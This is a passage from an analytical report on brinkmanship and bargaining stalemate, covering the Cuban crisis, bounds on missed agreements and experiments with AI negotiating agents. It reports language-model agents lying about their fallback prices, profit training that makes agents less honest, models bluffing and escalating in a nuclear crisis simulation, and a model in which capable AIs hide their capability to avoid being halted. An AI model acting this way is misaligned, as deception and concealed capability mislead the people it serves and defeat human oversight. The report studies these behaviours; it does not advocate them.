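The two models differ on whether brinkmanship helps the parties reach a deal because the risk comes from different actions. In Herrera and colleagues' model, rejecting a proposal creates the risk, so both parties have a reason to accept more proposals. In Rasmusen's model, demanding more creates the risk, and the players' efforts cancel out, so they gain nothing by taking it.

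### Can the agents control the risk?

The lower-limit result assumes that both agents know the risk and can end it as soon as they choose. The Cuban crisis is a good test of these assumptions because historians now know much about what happened on both sides.

Neither leader had full control of his forces. Defense Secretary McNamara told the US Navy to enforce the blockade more gently than usual, but the Navy mostly followed its standard procedures. On 27 October, a Soviet commander in Cuba interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down an American U-2 plane. Dixit and colleagues give one account of that day in which US aircraft dropped flares near a Soviet submarine, and its captain ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. A colleague, who was still outside because a signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower ahead of him, saw the Americans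 signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

People on the same side also judged the danger very differently. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and reportedly later put it between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, a junior adviser at the time, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because his group hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control.

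The lower-limit result does not hold when agents make errors like this. Suppose that each round carries a 2% risk, but both agents think it is 0.5%. An agent with a limit of 4% will hold out for eight rounds, by which time the true cumulative risk is about 15%. If the other agent's limit is 10%, the true risk exceeds both limits even though both agents followed their plans. An observer could also mistake their error for resolve. Dixit and colleagues make the same point about Cuba, where both sides may have held out because they were very determined or because they underestimated the danger.

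To estimate the danger, Dixit and colleagues modelled the crisis as a 13-day contest in which each side decides every day whether to concede. They assumed that the daily risk of disaster started at 1%, rose through Kennedy's estimates and reached 100% on the last day, when the planned invasion would have gone ahead. This gave a cumulative probability of disaster of nearly 60%. They stress that the result depends heavily on their guesses about the daily risks, and it is better evidence of how fast such risks add up than of how close the world came to war.

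Deciding to concede also doesn't end the danger straight away. By 25 October, Soviet leaders were willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but they kept looking for a better deal, and the United States didn't know they would accept this one. The U-2 and submarine incidents happened two days later. The Soviet Union might have withdrawn the missiles on similar terms without those last days of risk.

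The side that gets its way must also be able to remove the risk quickly, or the other side gains little by conceding. Some American military leaders still wanted to attack after the Soviet Union had backed down. If conceding leaves an agent with a 1% chance of disaster, and winning leaves it with none, its payoff from conceding falls from 0.3 to about 0.2. Its critical risk then rises from 4% to about 5%. So a threatener that can't restrain its own side makes the opponent more willing to hold out.

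### What changes when agents act quickly?

Speed alone needn't make brinkmanship more dangerous. If Nalebuff's result holds, two programs that go through a thousand rounds in a second will stop at the same level of risk as two governments that take a month. But this assumes that whoever decides when to stop can keep up. Suppose each round carries a 2% risk of disaster, and a human supervisor wants to stop after two rounds, when the cumulative risk is about 4%. If ten more rounds pass before the supervisor can intervene, the cumulative risk rises to about 22%.

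Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) discuss this danger for automated nuclear systems in *Out of the Loop*, citing the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a nuclear strike couldn't be reversed. Supervisors may also trust a machine too much to stop it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. Someone used to relying on the system might have reported the attack.

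Automation could help both sides estimate the risk more accurately, for example by processing warning data faster than people can. But a system would have very little real data on nuclear war to learn from, and a system given poor data can be worse than none. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly information that fitted their existing view of the United States as aggressive, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

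The ability to step back may change the most, because removing it can make a threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 people in the UK to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. About half read that Putin would make the final decision, and the rest read that a computer would launch automatically. The second group rated the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11% of the first group.

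The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Schwartz and Horowitz call the results of their three experiments, one of them with 117 members of the UK Parliament, "somewhat inconsistent". The experiments also measured how people respond to an automated threat, not how automated agents behave. Researchers have begun to study the agents' behavior by having language models play out simulated nuclear crises. An automatic launch is also closer to a commitment than to a threat that leaves something to chance. Chance enters because the system might react to a false alarm, even if the target does everything the threatener wants.

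Agents could also back down faster than any government if their owners let them. A program with a fixed limit on risk would stop there, even if one more round seemed likely to be enough. But an opponent that can read the program will know exactly when it gives way and can plan to hold out slightly longer. The owner therefore has a reason to hide the limit, which leaves it unclear which side has more resolve, or to set it higher than the risk the owner wants to take.

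## Can the probability of stalemate be bounded?

Someone who lets two programs bargain for them may want to know in advance how often the talks could fail. Whether they can bound that rate depends on what they know about the agents, such as how good each agent's fallback could be, how large the surplus usually is, or how far each agent can exaggerate.

### When one split suits every type

The probability of stalemate can be bounded at zero if the agents' highest possible disagreement payoffs add up to no more than the pie, because some fixed split is then acceptable to every type. For example, if agent 1's disagreement payoff is never above 0.5 and agent 2's is never above 0.4, a split of 0.55 to 0.45 always gives each agent more than it would get by disagreeing. If the agents can only accept or reject that split, they don't report their disagreement payoffs, so they can't exaggerate them.

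The uniform example fails this condition because each fallback can be as high as 1. But if both agents know that a stalemate would lower each agent's payoff by an extra L, an agent with an original fallback of d gets d − L without a deal, so it accepts half the pie if d is at most 1/2 + L. For L up to 1/2, both agents accept an equal split with probability (1/2 + L)². That probability is 25% with no extra loss, 36% with L = 0.1 and 81% with L = 0.4. If L is at least 1/2, both always accept.

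Below that point, the fixed split can do worse than ordinary bargaining. At L = 0.1, the double auction's linear equilibrium produces a deal about 40% of the time. Increasing the loss can also do more harm at first. With the equal split, the extra damage averages about 0.13 per negotiation at L = 0.1 and 0.22 at L = 0.25, before falling towards zero at larger values of L.

The condition shows that a safe rule exists, but the agents may not use it. In the first example, any split that gives agent 1 between 0.5 and 0.6 would work, so the agents can still fail to agree on which one to use. An agent that has already committed to demanding 0.7 will also reject every safe split.

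### What certainty costs

A fixed split gives an agent with a good fallback no more than an agent with a poor one, which may seem unfair. But in the 2024 version of their paper, van Damme and Lang prove that the split can't respond to the fallbacks in two important cases if the agents must always reach an efficient deal. Their agents know what every possible deal is worth to each side and that some deal is better for both than none, but each keeps its own fallback, or disagreement payoff, private. If the two fallbacks are statistically independent, an agent's expected payoff can't depend on its fallback. The same is true of correlated fallbacks if the efficient deals lie on a straight line, as they do when the agents divide a pie, and every combination of possible fallbacks has some chance of occurring (full support).

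When the agents' fallbacks are independent, the argument starts from the revelation principle, which lets us consider only rules under which honest reporting is an equilibrium. If the rule always produces a deal, an agent never receives its fallback, so the fallback doesn't affect how much the agent values any outcome. Because the fallbacks are independent, an agent's own fallback also carries no information about the other's report. Every type of agent 1 therefore faces the same choice among lotteries over deals and ranks them the same way. If one report led to a better lottery than another, every type would choose it, so honesty can be an equilibrium only if all reports are equally good.

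For example, suppose that agent 2's fallback is known to be 0.2, while agent 1's is either 0.1 (the weaker type) or 0.4 (the stronger type). The split formula would give agent 1 a share of 0.45 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. But if a deal is certain, agent 1 will always claim 0.4. The only way to make the weaker type honest is to let the talks fail sometimes when agent 1 claims 0.4. If they fail with probability q, the weaker type expects 0.6(1 − q) + 0.1q from lying and 0.45 from telling the truth, so q must be at least 30% to remove the gain from lying. At q = 30%, the stronger type expects 0.54, which is still more than the weaker type gets, but the agents lose 30% of the deals they could have made when agent 1's fallback is 0.4.

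The same reasoning shows how much a fallback can matter when a small risk of failure is allowed. Let q be the chance of no deal for an agent that reports a fallback of h. An agent with a lower fallback, l, could make the same report and face the same deals and the same risk. It would do worse than the stronger type only when the talks fail, and then by h − l. So if honesty is an equilibrium, the stronger type's expected payoff can exceed the weaker type's by at most

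q(h − l).

With q = 5% and fallbacks of 0.1 and 0.4, the difference is at most 0.015. Van Damme and Lang acknowledge that a small chance of disagreement lets payoffs depend on fallbacks, but they don't find this attractive, because the agents might renegotiate.

Equal division of the gains would lead to disagreement far more often. Suppose a rule must give every type of both agents the same expected gain over its fallback. An agent whose fallback is higher by 0.3 must then expect exactly 0.3 more, which by the formula above requires q = 1. Van Damme and Lang show that, with independent fallbacks, such a rule ends in disagreement unless both agents have their lowest possible fallback. When everyone knows the fallbacks, equal division always produces a deal.

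If the rule always divides the whole pie, agent 1's expected share cannot depend on its fallback, even when the two agents' fallbacks are correlated. Correlation can give agent 2 some reason to believe agent 1's claim, for example if agent 1 usually has a good fallback when agent 2 has a poor one. But whatever one agent gains from its report the other loses, so the choice of reports is a game of pure conflict. Agent 1 can guarantee itself some average share v by choosing its reports well, and agent 2 can guarantee itself 1 − v. No type of agent 1 will settle for less than v. If some type expected more than v, agent 2 would on average get less than the 1 − v it can guarantee. So every type of agent 1 expects exactly v.

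This proof fails if some combinations of fallbacks are impossible. Suppose that one agent always has a fallback of 0.1 and the other 0.4, and only they know who has which. A rule could give 0.7 to the agent that reports 0.4 and 0.3 to the one that reports 0.1, and allow no deal if the reports match. The weaker agent would get 0.1 instead of 0.3 if it lied, so both agents are honest and always reach a deal. The threat of stalemate keeps them honest, but a stalemate does occur if one of them misreports its fallback by mistake. The proof can also fail with three agents whose fallbacks are correlated, or when the efficient deals don't lie on a straight line.

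These results limit the standard negotiating advice, found in Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes*, that a bargainer should improve its best alternative to a deal. Van Damme and Lang note that when this alternative is private, the outcome may not depend on how good it is. Agents also don't have to reveal their alternatives, which is an advantage if that information is sensitive.

### Guarantees in a crisis

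In a crisis, the bargaining rules may be unclear. States can make demands in any order, use a mediator or break off the talks, so a result about one procedure may not hold for another. Fey and Ramsay avoid this problem by proving results for every procedure that lets each side reject the final terms and fight.

Peace can be guaranteed if the states' costs of fighting are the only private information. Suppose both states know that state 1 would win a war with probability p. An arbitrator can offer state 1 a share p of the territory and state 2 the rest. Since war is costly, neither state gains by refusing. Fey and Ramsay also show that if each state's cost could be as low as zero, every equilibrium that always avoids war gives the states exactly p and 1 − p on average. A state with low costs of war then gets no more than one with high costs, so states can gain from greater resolve only if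 there is some risk of war.

A leader who backs down after a public threat may be punished politically at home, which is known as an audience cost. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) finds that however audience costs are designed, a leader's payoff in any always-peaceful procedure still does not depend on the leader's private information.

Private information about military strength makes peace harder to guarantee, because one state's strength also affects what the other can expect from a war. The strongest type of each state will settle only if it gets at least what it expects from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. Every weaker type must get the same expected settlement, or it would pretend to be stronger. The two strongest types' expected war payoffs must therefore add up to no more than the value of the prize. Fey and Ramsay prove that some procedure can guarantee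 peace if and only if this condition holds.

Suppose, for example, that each state's strength t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that state 1 wins with probability 1/2 + (t1 − t2)/2. The strongest type of either state expects to win 75% of the time, so if war costs each state 0.2, that type expects 0.55 from fighting. The two payoffs add up to 1.1, which exceeds the prize of 1, so no procedure can guarantee peace, even though peace would always save the states a combined 0.4. To guarantee peace, the combined cost of war would have to be at least 0.5, or a third party would have to add 0.1 to the prize. Fey and Ramsay warn that when the costs of war are low, the subsidy needed may be almost as large as the prize.

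Such a guarantee also depends on the bargaining procedure. In one model they discuss, state 1 makes a single offer to state 2, which alone knows how likely state 1 is to win a war. If that probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, some procedure can guarantee peace once the combined cost of war reaches 0.2. But with a single offer from state 1, peace is guaranteed only if the combined cost is at least 0.4. At lower costs, state 1 prefers to ask for more and risk a war.

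More rounds of talks may not help. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, study crises in which only one state has private information. They find that the equilibria of a wide range of procedures have the same risk of war and division of benefits as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. All types of that state that settle must get the same terms, since otherwise a type getting worse terms would imitate one getting better terms. The types for which those terms aren't good enough fight. In the earlier example of states A and B, A's preferred demand of 0.65 led to war 37.5% of the time. Keeping the risk below 10% would require terms that leave A with less than 0.54, however long the states talk.

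Fey and Kenkel also looked at real crises and found no statistically significant evidence that those with an ultimatum were more likely to escalate to war, which is only weak support for their theory. Their equivalence result doesn't cover some of the most dangerous crises, because it excludes brinkmanship that might trigger a war at random and bargaining tactics that change how destructive a war would be.

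### A bound that needs no equilibrium

The results so far assume that agents respond optimally to each other. A looser bound holds without this assumption. Its derivation takes a few lines and is original to this report.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 have true fallbacks d1 and d2 and report r1 and r2. They reach a deal whenever the reports add up to at most 1. Suppose also that something prevents each agent from overstating its fallback by more than e1 or e2 respectively. If they miss a feasible deal, the reports must add up to more than 1, so

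1 < r1 + r2 ≤ d1 + d2 + e1 + e2.

Subtracting d1 + d2 from both ends shows that the surplus, 1 − d1 − d2, is less than e1 + e2. The probability of a missed agreement is therefore at most the probability that a deal is feasible but its surplus is smaller than the combined exaggeration. This bound holds even if the agents are irrational or know nothing about each other, and even if their fallbacks are correlated. The sum e1 + e2 doesn't include overstated harms, which widen the apparent bargaining range.

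In the uniform example, agents in the linear equilibrium never overstate their fallbacks by more than 1/4. The bound is then the probability that the surplus lies between 0 and 1/2, which is

1/2 − (1/2)²/2 = 3/8,

compared with an actual rate of 7/32. The bound is loose because only agents with no fallback at all exaggerate by the full 1/4. When both do, the surplus is 1, so they still reach a deal.

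With a combined exaggeration of E, the bound in this example is E − E²/2. To keep missed agreements below 5% of all negotiations, E can be no more than about 0.051, or just over a fortieth of the pie for each agent. If the surplus were known to be at least 0.2, no deal would fail as long as E stayed below 0.2, even if no fixed split suited every type. The bound applies if something enforces a cap on exaggeration, so it is consistent with the impossibility results, which show that agents often have an incentive to exaggerate more than a cap would allow.

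The bound weakens only slightly if agents occasionally exceed their caps. If each agent has a 2% chance of doing so, the bound rises by at most four percentage points, whether or not the two agents' violations tend to coincide.

When n agents must all agree, they miss a feasible deal only if its surplus is less than the sum of their excesses, e1 + e2 + … + en. Two agents whose fallbacks total 0.8 can each overstate theirs by 0.025 and still reach a deal. Ten agents with the same total can't, because their claims add up to 1.05.

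The bound therefore soon becomes useless as the number of agents grows. Suppose all fallbacks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each agent may overstate by up to 1/4. With two agents, the bound allows three quarters of feasible deals to fail. With three agents it allows 63 out of 64, and with four it allows all of them. Exaggerations all push the total upwards, so they don't partly cancel out in a large group as random errors would.

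### From stalemate to catastrophe

A high probability of stalemate need not mean a high probability of catastrophe. If the danger is that an agent will carry out a threat after talks fail, the probability of catastrophe is the probability of stalemate multiplied by the probability that the agent then carries out the threat. In the uniform example, if agents carry out threats after 5% of missed agreements, catastrophe occurs in 7/32 × 5%, or about 1.1%, of all negotiations.

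But the agents also have no feasible agreement half the time. If threats follow 5% of those failures too, they add another 2.5%, for a total of about 3.6%. Perfect honesty would remove only the first 1.1% or so. If the chance per negotiation is fixed, even a small risk accumulates over many negotiations, as it does over the rounds of a standoff.

The 5% must be the chance that an agent carries out its threat given that the talks have failed. Using the share of all agents that would carry out a threat could badly understate the danger. Suppose 5% of negotiations involve an agent that would carry out its threat, and these agents are so stubborn that their talks always fail. Catastrophe then occurs in 5% of negotiations, not 1.1%, because the same agents cause both the stalemate and the damage.

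This calculation also leaves out accidents during the talks. If two agents use brinkmanship, a disaster may end negotiations that would otherwise have produced a deal. That risk has to be added separately to any bound based on the agents' claims.

### When no deal is acceptable to both

Bounds on missed agreements don't help if the bargaining range is empty. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, describes how this could happen between humans and an advanced AI. In the model, each side is a single party, and the two divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labor, institutions and infrastructure. The loss that humans could impose on it if bargaining failed is γ, measured as a fraction of the most it could produce.

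Consider an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. If it gives humans a share x and keeps its full productivity, it gets a fraction 1 − x of its maximum output. Without a deal it gets θ − γ. It therefore accepts only human shares below

1 − θ + γ.

If the AI would keep 90% of its productivity without humans, and humans could impose a loss of 5%, it accepts only shares below 0.15. If it needs nothing from humans and they can't impose any loss (θ = 1 and γ = 0), it accepts no positive share. Greater capability doesn't directly change the limit, but a loss of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows, so γ falls.

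Whether the range is empty also depends on what humans would accept. In Mohseni's model, a breakdown may leave them worse off than before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so humans need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. If humans would lose nothing in a breakdown, they reject any share below 0.2 and can't reach a deal with an AI that would give up at most 0.15. If they would lose half of their earlier payoff, the model's formula implies that they would accept any share above about 0.08. A deal is then possible (as long as it also covers what the AI needs to keep humans productive), but it would leave humans worse off than before AI.

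A lower rate of stalemate therefore does not always benefit the weaker side, and an empty bargaining range is not necessarily catastrophic. Mohseni accepts the objection that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from humans might leave them alone. The danger arises if it competes with them for land, energy or materials, or attacks them.

The model doesn't show that this situation will arise. Mohseni assumes that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable, and notes that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. An AI that cared enough about humans would also let them have a larger share than the limit above.

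### Where the bounds fail

Each bound needs information that may be hard to get. The figure of 3/8, for example, depends on the fallbacks being independent and uniformly distributed. If every deal had a surplus of 0.1 and the agents could overstate by a combined 0.2, they might miss every deal. Past negotiations may also be a poor guide to the distribution, because agents tend to settle easy cases quickly and leave those with little surplus for hard bargaining.

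Agents can also have reasons to hide the relevant facts. In another of Mohseni's results, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. If such systems aren't too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their capability, whether or not they are aligned with humans. This in effect understates their fallback, so humans may believe an acceptable deal exists when it doesn't.

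Even with accurate information, a calculation based on today's surplus would miss failures caused by later shifts in power. In a two-period version of the model, the AI may become more powerful after the first deal. Humans may then halt its development, even though some later share would be better for both sides, because the AI can't commit to offering that share.

If agents' claims have no limit, the only bound on the probability of stalemate is the probability that a deal is feasible. Capping what an agent reports has no effect if the agent can commit to refusing terms that its report implies it would accept.

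Correlated errors cause a different problem. Suppose each of two agents has a 2% chance of exceeding its cap. If the errors are independent, both agents exceed their caps in 0.04% of negotiations. If the agents are copies of the same program and share a flaw, both might do so in 2%. The bound above allows for this because it adds the two chances instead of multiplying them, but an estimate that assumes independence would be 50 times too low. Errors can also be correlated across negotiations, so a hundred pairs of agents with the same flaw may have a low average failure rate and still all fail on the same day.

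Agents may also disagree about the odds without either lying. Van Damme and Lang's results and those of Fey and Ramsay assume a common prior, which means the agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in their private information. In Fearon's example of two evenly matched states that are each sure of winning, both would honestly report a fallback of 0.8 of the prize, although their true fallbacks are 0.3. The bound on exaggeration still holds if e1 and e2 include such errors, here 0.5 each. But lie detection wouldn't catch these errors, and rewarding honesty wouldn't change either report.

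## Do today's AI agents exaggerate, threaten and deadlock?

Game theory can show when an agent would gain by exaggerating, but not how often agents exaggerate or how many deals they lose by it. Researchers have begun to measure both with large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can write messages and choose actions. In a typical experiment, two copies of a model take opposing roles and negotiate. The researchers set each side's true fallback, so they can spot false claims and tell a missed agreement from a case where no deal was possible.

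### Lying about the fallback

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over groceries such as rice, salt and bread. Each agent had a limit, the price at which it could buy or sell on the open market if the talks failed. In each of up to six rounds, both agents wrote a message and named a price at the same time. The talks followed the rules of the double auction, except that the agents could try again if the bid was below the ask.

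The five language models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each bargained against itself in 320 trials, 80 in each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range that limit came from.

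The seller's minimum price for a kilogram of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so every possible pair could have agreed on $2.10. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agents could in principle have avoided every stalemate.

They nearly did. Deal rates were between 97.5% and 100% in every condition, which means that only about 11 of the 1,600 trials failed.

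The agents were much less honest than this suggests. A judge, GPT-5.2, could see both limits and rated honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant an outright lie about the limit, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant keeping quiet about unhelpful facts without misleading anyone. When only one agent knew both limits, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the language model and the role.

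In one trial where each agent knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have sold a loaf of bread elsewhere for $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and later said it couldn't go below $2.30. They traded at $2.30. The buyer's limit was $2.64, so the seller got 74% of the surplus.

On average, however, the better-informed agent got the smaller share of the surplus. The buyer got between 58% and 70% when only the seller knew both sides' limits, and the seller got between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since an agent that knows what the other will accept should be able to demand nearly all of the surplus.

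Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the informed agents gave way to ambitious opening offers, and that their misleading claims weren't convincing enough to move the price. They also point to the uninformed agents' credulity, which the judge rated slightly above neutral. But credulity can't explain the result, because agents that believed false claims should have ended up with less.

The lies barely lowered the deal rate, probably because the agents weren't bound by what they had written. A seller that claimed a floor of $2.30 could still accept $2.20 in the next round. In the reporting game, by contrast, a single pair of incompatible claims ended the talks. The grocery experiment also didn't test a more dangerous kind of exaggeration, overstating the harm one could do, because neither agent could hurt the other.

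The honesty scores are approximate because one language model assigned them all, including those for its own dialogues. The experiment also can't show that dishonest language models earn more than honest ones. Each model played both the buyer and the seller, so its average share was bound to be close to half the surplus as long as nearly every trial ended in a deal.

### Training for profit

A company that uses a bargaining agent may want to train it to earn as much as possible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the effects of such training on Qwen3-8B, another small language model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with nothing added for lying.

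They trained agents with two methods, GRPO and CISPO, and compared each with the original agent on the same scenarios. Buyers were trained for the condition where only the buyer knew both limits. In that condition, a trained buyer paid about 45% of the surplus less than the original, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. In the corresponding condition for sellers, GRPO raised prices by 35% of the surplus and lowered honesty by 0.44, while CISPO raised prices by 47% and lowered honesty by 0.72.

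Training also lowered the sellers' deal rate, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. An agent that maximizes only its own payoff may accept some lost deals in return for better terms, as in the earlier calculation where exaggerating was worthwhile up to a 22% risk of failure. But the CISPO seller seems to have bargained too hard even by that standard, since training raised its average payoff by 0.18 of the surplus, compared with 0.31 for the GRPO seller.

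The CISPO seller's average price was above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer often agreed anyway, even though it could have bought the same goods for less on the market. A trained agent can therefore do harm without causing a stalemate if the other agent doesn't stick to its own limit.

When the researchers trained a single language model to bargain against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and the agents made fewer deals. With CISPO, in the condition where only the buyer knew both limits, the share of the available surplus that the agents collected fell from 90% to 83%. Since every deal collects all of the surplus, missed agreements must have risen from about 10% to about 17%.

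Reading the agents' messages might not reveal this change. In one example, the original pair and the jointly trained pair made similar remarks about finding a fair price for some salt. The original pair traded at $5.84, while the trained pair traded at $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17.

This is fairly good evidence that training for profit can make an agent less honest, but it comes from one small language model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The judge's scores also don't isolate one agent's behaviour. When a buyer trained with CISPO faced an untrained seller, the seller's honesty score fell too, by about 0.1. The clearest result comes from an extra GRPO run that used the payoffs themselves instead of ranking the attempts against each other. The buyer's honesty score fell by 0.30, and the untrained seller's scores didn't change significantly.

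### Deadlock without private fallbacks

Agents can also fail to agree when both know exactly what will happen without a deal. In Zhou, Chen and Li's *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), one agent represents all the self-driving cars on a road and the other all the human drivers. They have up to five rounds to agree, and in each round both claim a share of the road. If the claims add up to no more than the whole road, each agent gets what it claimed, much as in Nash's demand game. If they don't agree in any round, each side gets a share proportional to its number of vehicles. Each round of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10%.

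Whenever the two sides failed to agree, they missed a deal that would have been better for both. For example, if there were equal numbers of each kind of vehicle, each side would get half the road after a failure, but four rounds of delay would reduce the value of that half to 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. If each had claimed half in the first round, both would have got 0.5.

Two copies of Gemma3-12B, a small language model from Google, failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 trials, or 31%. Agreement depended heavily on their instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told both agents to look for a fair division, the agents agreed at least 99% of the time. When they told both to bargain aggressively and get as much of the road as possible, the agents agreed only about 31% of the time. Agreement rates were in between when one agent had each set of instructions.

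More knowledge didn't reliably help the agents agree. In half the trials, they received general facts about traffic, such as that human drivers need longer safety gaps. When the human drivers' agent wanted fairness and the self-driving cars' agent was aggressive, these facts lowered the agreement rate from 70% to 55%. This may be because the facts gave each side new arguments for a larger share.

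In one failed negotiation, the two agents' claims added up to 1.05 in the first round and 1.42 in the last. After one agent pressed the other to change its position, the other raised its claim 67% of the time in the failed negotiations and 42% of the time in the successful ones. Its messages were about equally confrontational in both.

The deadline may have made agents less willing to compromise. In the fifth round, delay reduces the value of a deal as much as it reduces the value of the fallback, so there is no longer any surplus to share. An agent whose fallback is half the road then has no reason to accept less than half. Both agents would have more reason to settle if missing the deadline brought an extra loss.

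There was little visible deception in these failures. Each agent also wrote down a private target that the other couldn't see, and its public claim often matched that target. Threats were too rare to analyse, and an agent had little to threaten with except a higher claim in the next round. The agents often just demanded incompatible shares and refused to back down.

### Walking away from a bad deal

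In experiments where a deal is always feasible, a high deal rate doesn't show that an agent bargains well, because an agent that agrees to anything would have one too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, introduced a test called TERMS-BENCH that includes negotiations where no price is acceptable to both sides and counts how often the agent agrees to one anyway.

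The tested agent bargains against a program with fixed rules instead of a second language model. The program never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so if the two sides agree when no deal is feasible, the tested agent must have accepted something worse than its own fallback. The untrained buyers made the same mistake against the CISPO seller.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on 1,800 negotiations each. The leading models had deal rates close to the maximum, but differed in how much of the surplus they obtained, how well they judged the other side's limit, and how well they followed the rules of the negotiation. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent the other side's true limit. If an agent does better with this information, it had been doing badly partly because it misjudged the other side, but if it still does badly, it doesn't know how to use the information.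 The informed agents in the grocery experiment also seem not to have known how to use what they were told.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

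In every turn, both sides announced what they would do, then privately chose their actual action from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored the options for severity, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for full nuclear war. The players saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the scores. The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the player whose action had changed knew that it was an accident.

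Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude's reliability depended on how severe the action was:

| Severity of Claude's action | As announced | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Only the middle column of figures shows Claude threatening more harm than it carried out. At high levels it never bluffed like this, and it usually did more than it had announced. In the bargaining models, by contrast, an agent gains by making its threat look larger. But an agent that plans to attack may prefer to surprise its opponent, as Japan did by hiding its strength before the war of 1904.

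GPT-5.2 did bluff, and its bluffing affected how others read it. Near the end of one game, it announced an action scored at 350 but took one scored at 80. In the next turn it announced a nuclear campaign scored at 725 and chose it. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2's actions didn't always match its words, so it expected a conventional attack. Germany discounted Russia's warning in July 1914 for a similar reason. An accident in the simulation then turned the campaign into full nuclear war.

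### Did the threats work?

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The other side de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at or above the tactical level. However, these figures combine threats with actual attacks, and an opponent that didn't de-escalate may have stayed at the same level rather than escalated. It would also help to know how often players de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

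Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from very small ones to complete surrender, and no player chose any of them. The mildest action anyone took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. Each game had a winner and a loser, and 86% ended in a knockout. The players couldn't sign a treaty or divide a prize, so a concession mostly brought a player closer to losing. The simulation therefore resembles the brinkmanship contests described earlier more than bargaining over a pie, and it can't show how often agents miss a deal both would prefer.

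Payne also argues that conflict came faster when both sides found each other credible, but this rests on three games in which a language model played itself, and their results conflict too much to support a general rule. The two Claude players had high credibility, crossed a nuclear threshold on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two GPT-5.2 players also had high credibility, but their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Gemini players had low credibility and crossed a nuclear threshold on the first turn.

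There is better evidence that the effect of an agent's credibility depends on what others believe it will do. In games without a deadline, opponents believed GPT-5.2 and expected restraint, so they judged it safe to attack. It lost all four of those games against other language models, even though it had more nuclear weapons.

### What deadlines changed

In Payne's scenarios that had a deadline, the order of the winners reversed. The table leaves out games in which a language model played itself.

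| | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The most severe action it took in a game had a median score of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it.

The formula for critical risk may explain this. Early on, a player that is behind can hold back and still have time to recover. Near the deadline, holding back means certain defeat, so the payoff from conceding falls. In the earlier example, the critical risk rises from 4% to 7% if conceding becomes worth nothing.

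There were few games, but GPT-5.2's reversal is unlikely to be pure luck. If the deadline had made no difference, all six of its wins would have fallen among its eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. Other differences between the scenarios are harder to rule out as the cause. As Payne acknowledges, each deadline was part of a particular story, so no model played the same crisis both with and without a deadline.

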